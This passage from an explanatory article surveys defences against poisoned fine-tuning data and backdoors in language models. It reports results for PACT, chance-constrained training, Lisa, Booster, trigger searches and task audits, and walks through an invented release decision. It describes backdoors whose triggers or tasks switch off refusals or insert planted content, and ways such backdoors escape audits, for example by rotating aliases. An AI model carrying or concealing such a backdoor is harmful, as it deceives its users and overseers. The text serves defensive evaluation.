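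The short list of words accounts for less of this than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, the harmful-response rate was 73.0% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Changing the reference model's input lowered it much further, to 10.5%. On a poisoned example, that input would normally be the harmful request and the start of a compliant answer, which together make refusal words less likely. PACT mixes in the reference model's predictions from the answer alone.

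In Llama-3.1-8B, PACT reduced harmful responses from 9.5% before tuning to zero after. The tuned model may simply refuse more requests of every kind, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests.

### Limiting how many answers get worse

A penalty on average behaviour can miss serious failures on a few requests. Suppose a developer measures how tuning changes the log-probability of each of 100 safe answers. If 90 rise by 0.2 and ten fall by 1.8, the average change is zero, even though each of those ten answers has lost about five-sixths of its probability.

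Chance-constrained training, the method that Entesari and Fazlyab propose, limits the number of such losses. For each of *n* harmful requests *x_i* with a safe answer *y_i*, let

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is positive when tuning has made the safe answer less likely. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

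where the term in the sum is 1 if the loss exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. They set τ to 0.1 and α to 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. In the example above, 10% do, so the constraint rules that model out.

A count has no useful gradient, so training replaces each term with a larger quantity that has one, max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0), with β = 10. At these settings the expression simplifies to max(10Δ_i, 0), and the constraint becomes

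$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

So in practice the method limits an average, but one in which gains on some answers can't offset losses on others. In the example, that average is 0.18, or 36 times the limit. Whenever an ordinary training step would break the limit, the method changes the step as little as possible to stay within it. This roughly doubles the time each step takes.

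These are the results at a 50% poison rate, in percent. The models had extra safety training before the fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Harmful-response rate before tuning | No defence | Chance-constrained | Accuracy before tuning | No defence | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
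| Qwen-3.5-9B, film reviews | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The method kept every model about as safe as it was before tuning, though by this judge Llama wasn't safe at all to begin with. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points. On mathematics, it cut the smaller Qwen model's gain from 46 points to 10, and Llama's 18-point gain by about half. The main comparison doesn't include models tuned on clean data, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been.

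The method also does less to limit the most harmful answers than its description implies. The judge gives each answer a probability of being harmful. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the cut-off for the highest-scoring tenth of answers rose from 0.78 before tuning to between 0.82 and 0.86 afterwards, depending on the task, even though the overall harmful-response rate didn't change.

### Which defences hold elsewhere

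People who design a defence usually choose the models and attacks they test it on. Three other groups have tested Lisa, all using film reviews mixed with roughly 10% harmful answers from the same collection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, reports one of these tests.

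| Who tested Lisa | Model | Passes through the data | Harmful-response rate without → with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 3 | 78.3 → 6.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 89.0 → 78.5 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | 20 | 43.7 → 42.1 |

Longer training may explain why Lisa nearly solved the problem in one case but hardly helped in two others, though the models and other settings also differed. Li and colleagues also report that Lisa left accuracy largely unaffected, but their models had barely learned the task and so had little accuracy to lose. They scored about 53% with or without Lisa on a task with two possible answers.

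Other defences are just as unreliable. SaLoRA keeps updates away from directions in the weights that matter for safety. In the survey, with 5% harmful answers, it lowered attack success from 96% to 84% in one model and from 94% to 88% in another, but it had no measurable effect in Entesari and Fazlyab's film-review tests. Wang and colleagues tested AsFT on poisoned mathematics data and found a harmful-response rate of 7% in Llama-3.2-1B and 95% in Llama-3.1-8B. Vaccine and Booster, which make a model more resistant before fine-tuning begins, left Qwen-3.5-4B more harmful than it was without a defence at every poison rate in Entesari and Fazlyab's film-review tests.

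In *TAMPERBENCH*, the largest independent test of that last kind of defence, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each pair of model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of settings for the one that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a general exam by at most a tenth. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. Only one hardened version, TAR, lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12, and hardening had already cut its exam score from 45% to 18%.

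Their attacker owns the weights and trains mostly on purely harmful data, and so has much more power than someone who can only slip a few examples into another party's dataset. A weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps, is closer to the retailer's problem. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 in the Llama-3-8B base model. Hardening may therefore help against light poisoning, but a developer would have to test it on the model it plans to use. The benchmark doesn't cover defences that act during fine-tuning, such as DER or PACT.

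### Testing for an unknown trigger

An ordinary safety test can reveal a general loss of refusals, but it is almost useless for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 440 ordinary prompts has a 4% chance of including it.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether an auditor could recover the trigger. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted copy of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply whether or not they resemble the trigger.

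A cruder method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger stands out once someone tests it. Someone who doesn't know the trigger may never test it, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases.

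The retailer has an advantage over this auditor because it still has the training data. A trigger word normally has to appear in the poisoned examples, so the retailer can build its list from words and phrases in each supplier's examples. This won't catch every trigger. In some of the 800 models, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" while the trigger was "Joe Biden", which appeared nowhere in the data. Hughes and colleagues also suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspect, even if nobody finds a trigger.

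Another approach is to screen users' requests for triggers after release. BEAT, one such detector, separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly in its designers' tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested it on five smaller models with a backdoor that removes refusals, the kind BEAT is designed to detect. When they allowed it to flag 5% of clean requests, it caught at most 2% of the triggered ones.

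### When the task is the trigger

Checking for a list of words won't expose a backdoor like those in PoisonForge, where the model inserts planted content whenever it does a certain task. Three of PoisonForge's designers, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), have since built an audit for this case. *Localize-and-Detect* compares the tuned model with the model it started from, using only their outputs.

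The audit first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks. At each position in an answer it compares their next-token probabilities *p* and *q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

and it keeps the three tasks on which the models differ most. Honest fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a second stage looks for planted content. It samples 90 answers per task from each model and raises an alarm if some word or phrase that never appears in the original model's answers appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's.

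They tested this on 216 models, each tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Most of the attacks it missed were weak. Of the 53 Llama attacks that put their content in at least 60% of answers, the audit caught 45. Skipping the first stage and checking all 141 tasks would have raised false alarms on 21 of the 30 clean models.

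The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the poisoned task was missing from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. When the honest data covered 100 of the listed tasks instead of 20, it identified the poisoned task for at most two of 12 models, although a shortlist of ten tasks brought that back up to eight. An attacker who rotated the planted content among five aliases escaped detection. The audit looks for repeated wording, so it isn't designed to find a task that only switches off refusals.

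Sun and colleagues also tested 18 of their poisoned models, which had no trigger, with an existing tool that reconstructs triggers. The tool flagged none of them, and it found the trigger in only two of four models that had one.

### Training a backdoor out

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may try to remove it by training the model on more refusals. This is risky because, like clean preference training, it may suppress the backdoor without removing it.

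Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in five models with 20 triggered examples among 440, using a long Shakespearean sentence as the trigger. They then trained each model on refusals of 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | With the trigger, before → after | Without the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 |
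| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety-trained | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

The repair worked in one of five attempts, and even that success is doubtful. It cut the attack's success rate on a Qwen model from 56% to 6%, but in three other experiments in the survey, the same attack on the same model succeeded 21%, 8% and 4% of the time before any repair. The drop may be partly due to an unusually high starting point.

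A more targeted method, BEEAR, doesn't need the trigger either. It searches for a change to the model's internal representations that makes the model comply with harmful requests, on the theory that a trigger causes a similar change, and then trains the model to refuse despite that change. BEEAR reduced attack success in the base Qwen model from 52% to zero. In the larger Llama base model, it reduced attack success only from 88% to 55%, and in the safety-trained version it raised attack success on one test set by 20 points. Pruning, which deletes the weights that seem most involved in harmful answers, raised that Llama base model's compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

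Checking whether any of these repairs worked requires testing the model with the trigger, which the developer doesn't have. If the training data and the reference model are still available, tuning the reference model again without the suspect supplier's data is safer than repairing the weights.

### A release decision

The retailer has now tuned an assistant on its screened and re-scored data, with safety examples mixed in. As a control, it tuned the same model several times on data written by its own staff, with the same settings and safety examples, and averaged the results.

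Before looking at any results, it set margins that allow a harmful-response rate at most 3 points above the control's and accuracy on product questions at most 2 points below. It also capped the harmful-response rate at 5%, in case the control itself turned out to be unsafe. A measure passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within the margin, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the result is unclear.

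These are the invented results for 1,000 harmful requests and 2,000 product questions, with intervals that reflect sampling error only:

| Measure | Control | New assistant | Difference in points (95% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 2.0% | 3.1% | +1.1 (−0.3 to +2.5) | +3 | Pass |
| Task accuracy | 84.0% | 83.1% | −0.9 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −2 | Unclear |

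The accuracy result doesn't pass yet, because the true drop could be as large as 3.2 points, even though the measured drop of 0.9 is well within the margin. Narrowing the interval enough takes about 9,000 questions, so the retailer tests both models on a fresh set of that size. The control scores 84.1% and the new assistant 83.3%, a difference of −0.8 points with an interval from −1.9 to +0.3, which just passes.

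The retailer had also written down what it would do in each case:

| Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Run the trigger search and the task audit, and release if they find nothing |
| Pass | Fail | Don't release; have the horticulturist check each supplier's answers, then retrain |
| Fail, or above the ceiling | Pass | Don't release; re-score the data for harmful answers, add safety examples and retrain |
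| Fail, or above the ceiling | Fail | Don't release; retrain with each supplier left out in turn to find the source |
| Unclear on either measure, with no failure | | Test with more questions, then decide |

The assistant has met both margins, so the retailer moves on to the trigger search. It takes 2,000 words and phrases that are unusually common in one supplier's work and adds each to 50 harmful requests. Most leave the harmful-response rate near 3%, but one reseller's slogan raises it to 70%. The retailer doesn't release the assistant. It removes everything that reseller supplied, tunes again from the reference model and repeats all the tests, including the one with the slogan.
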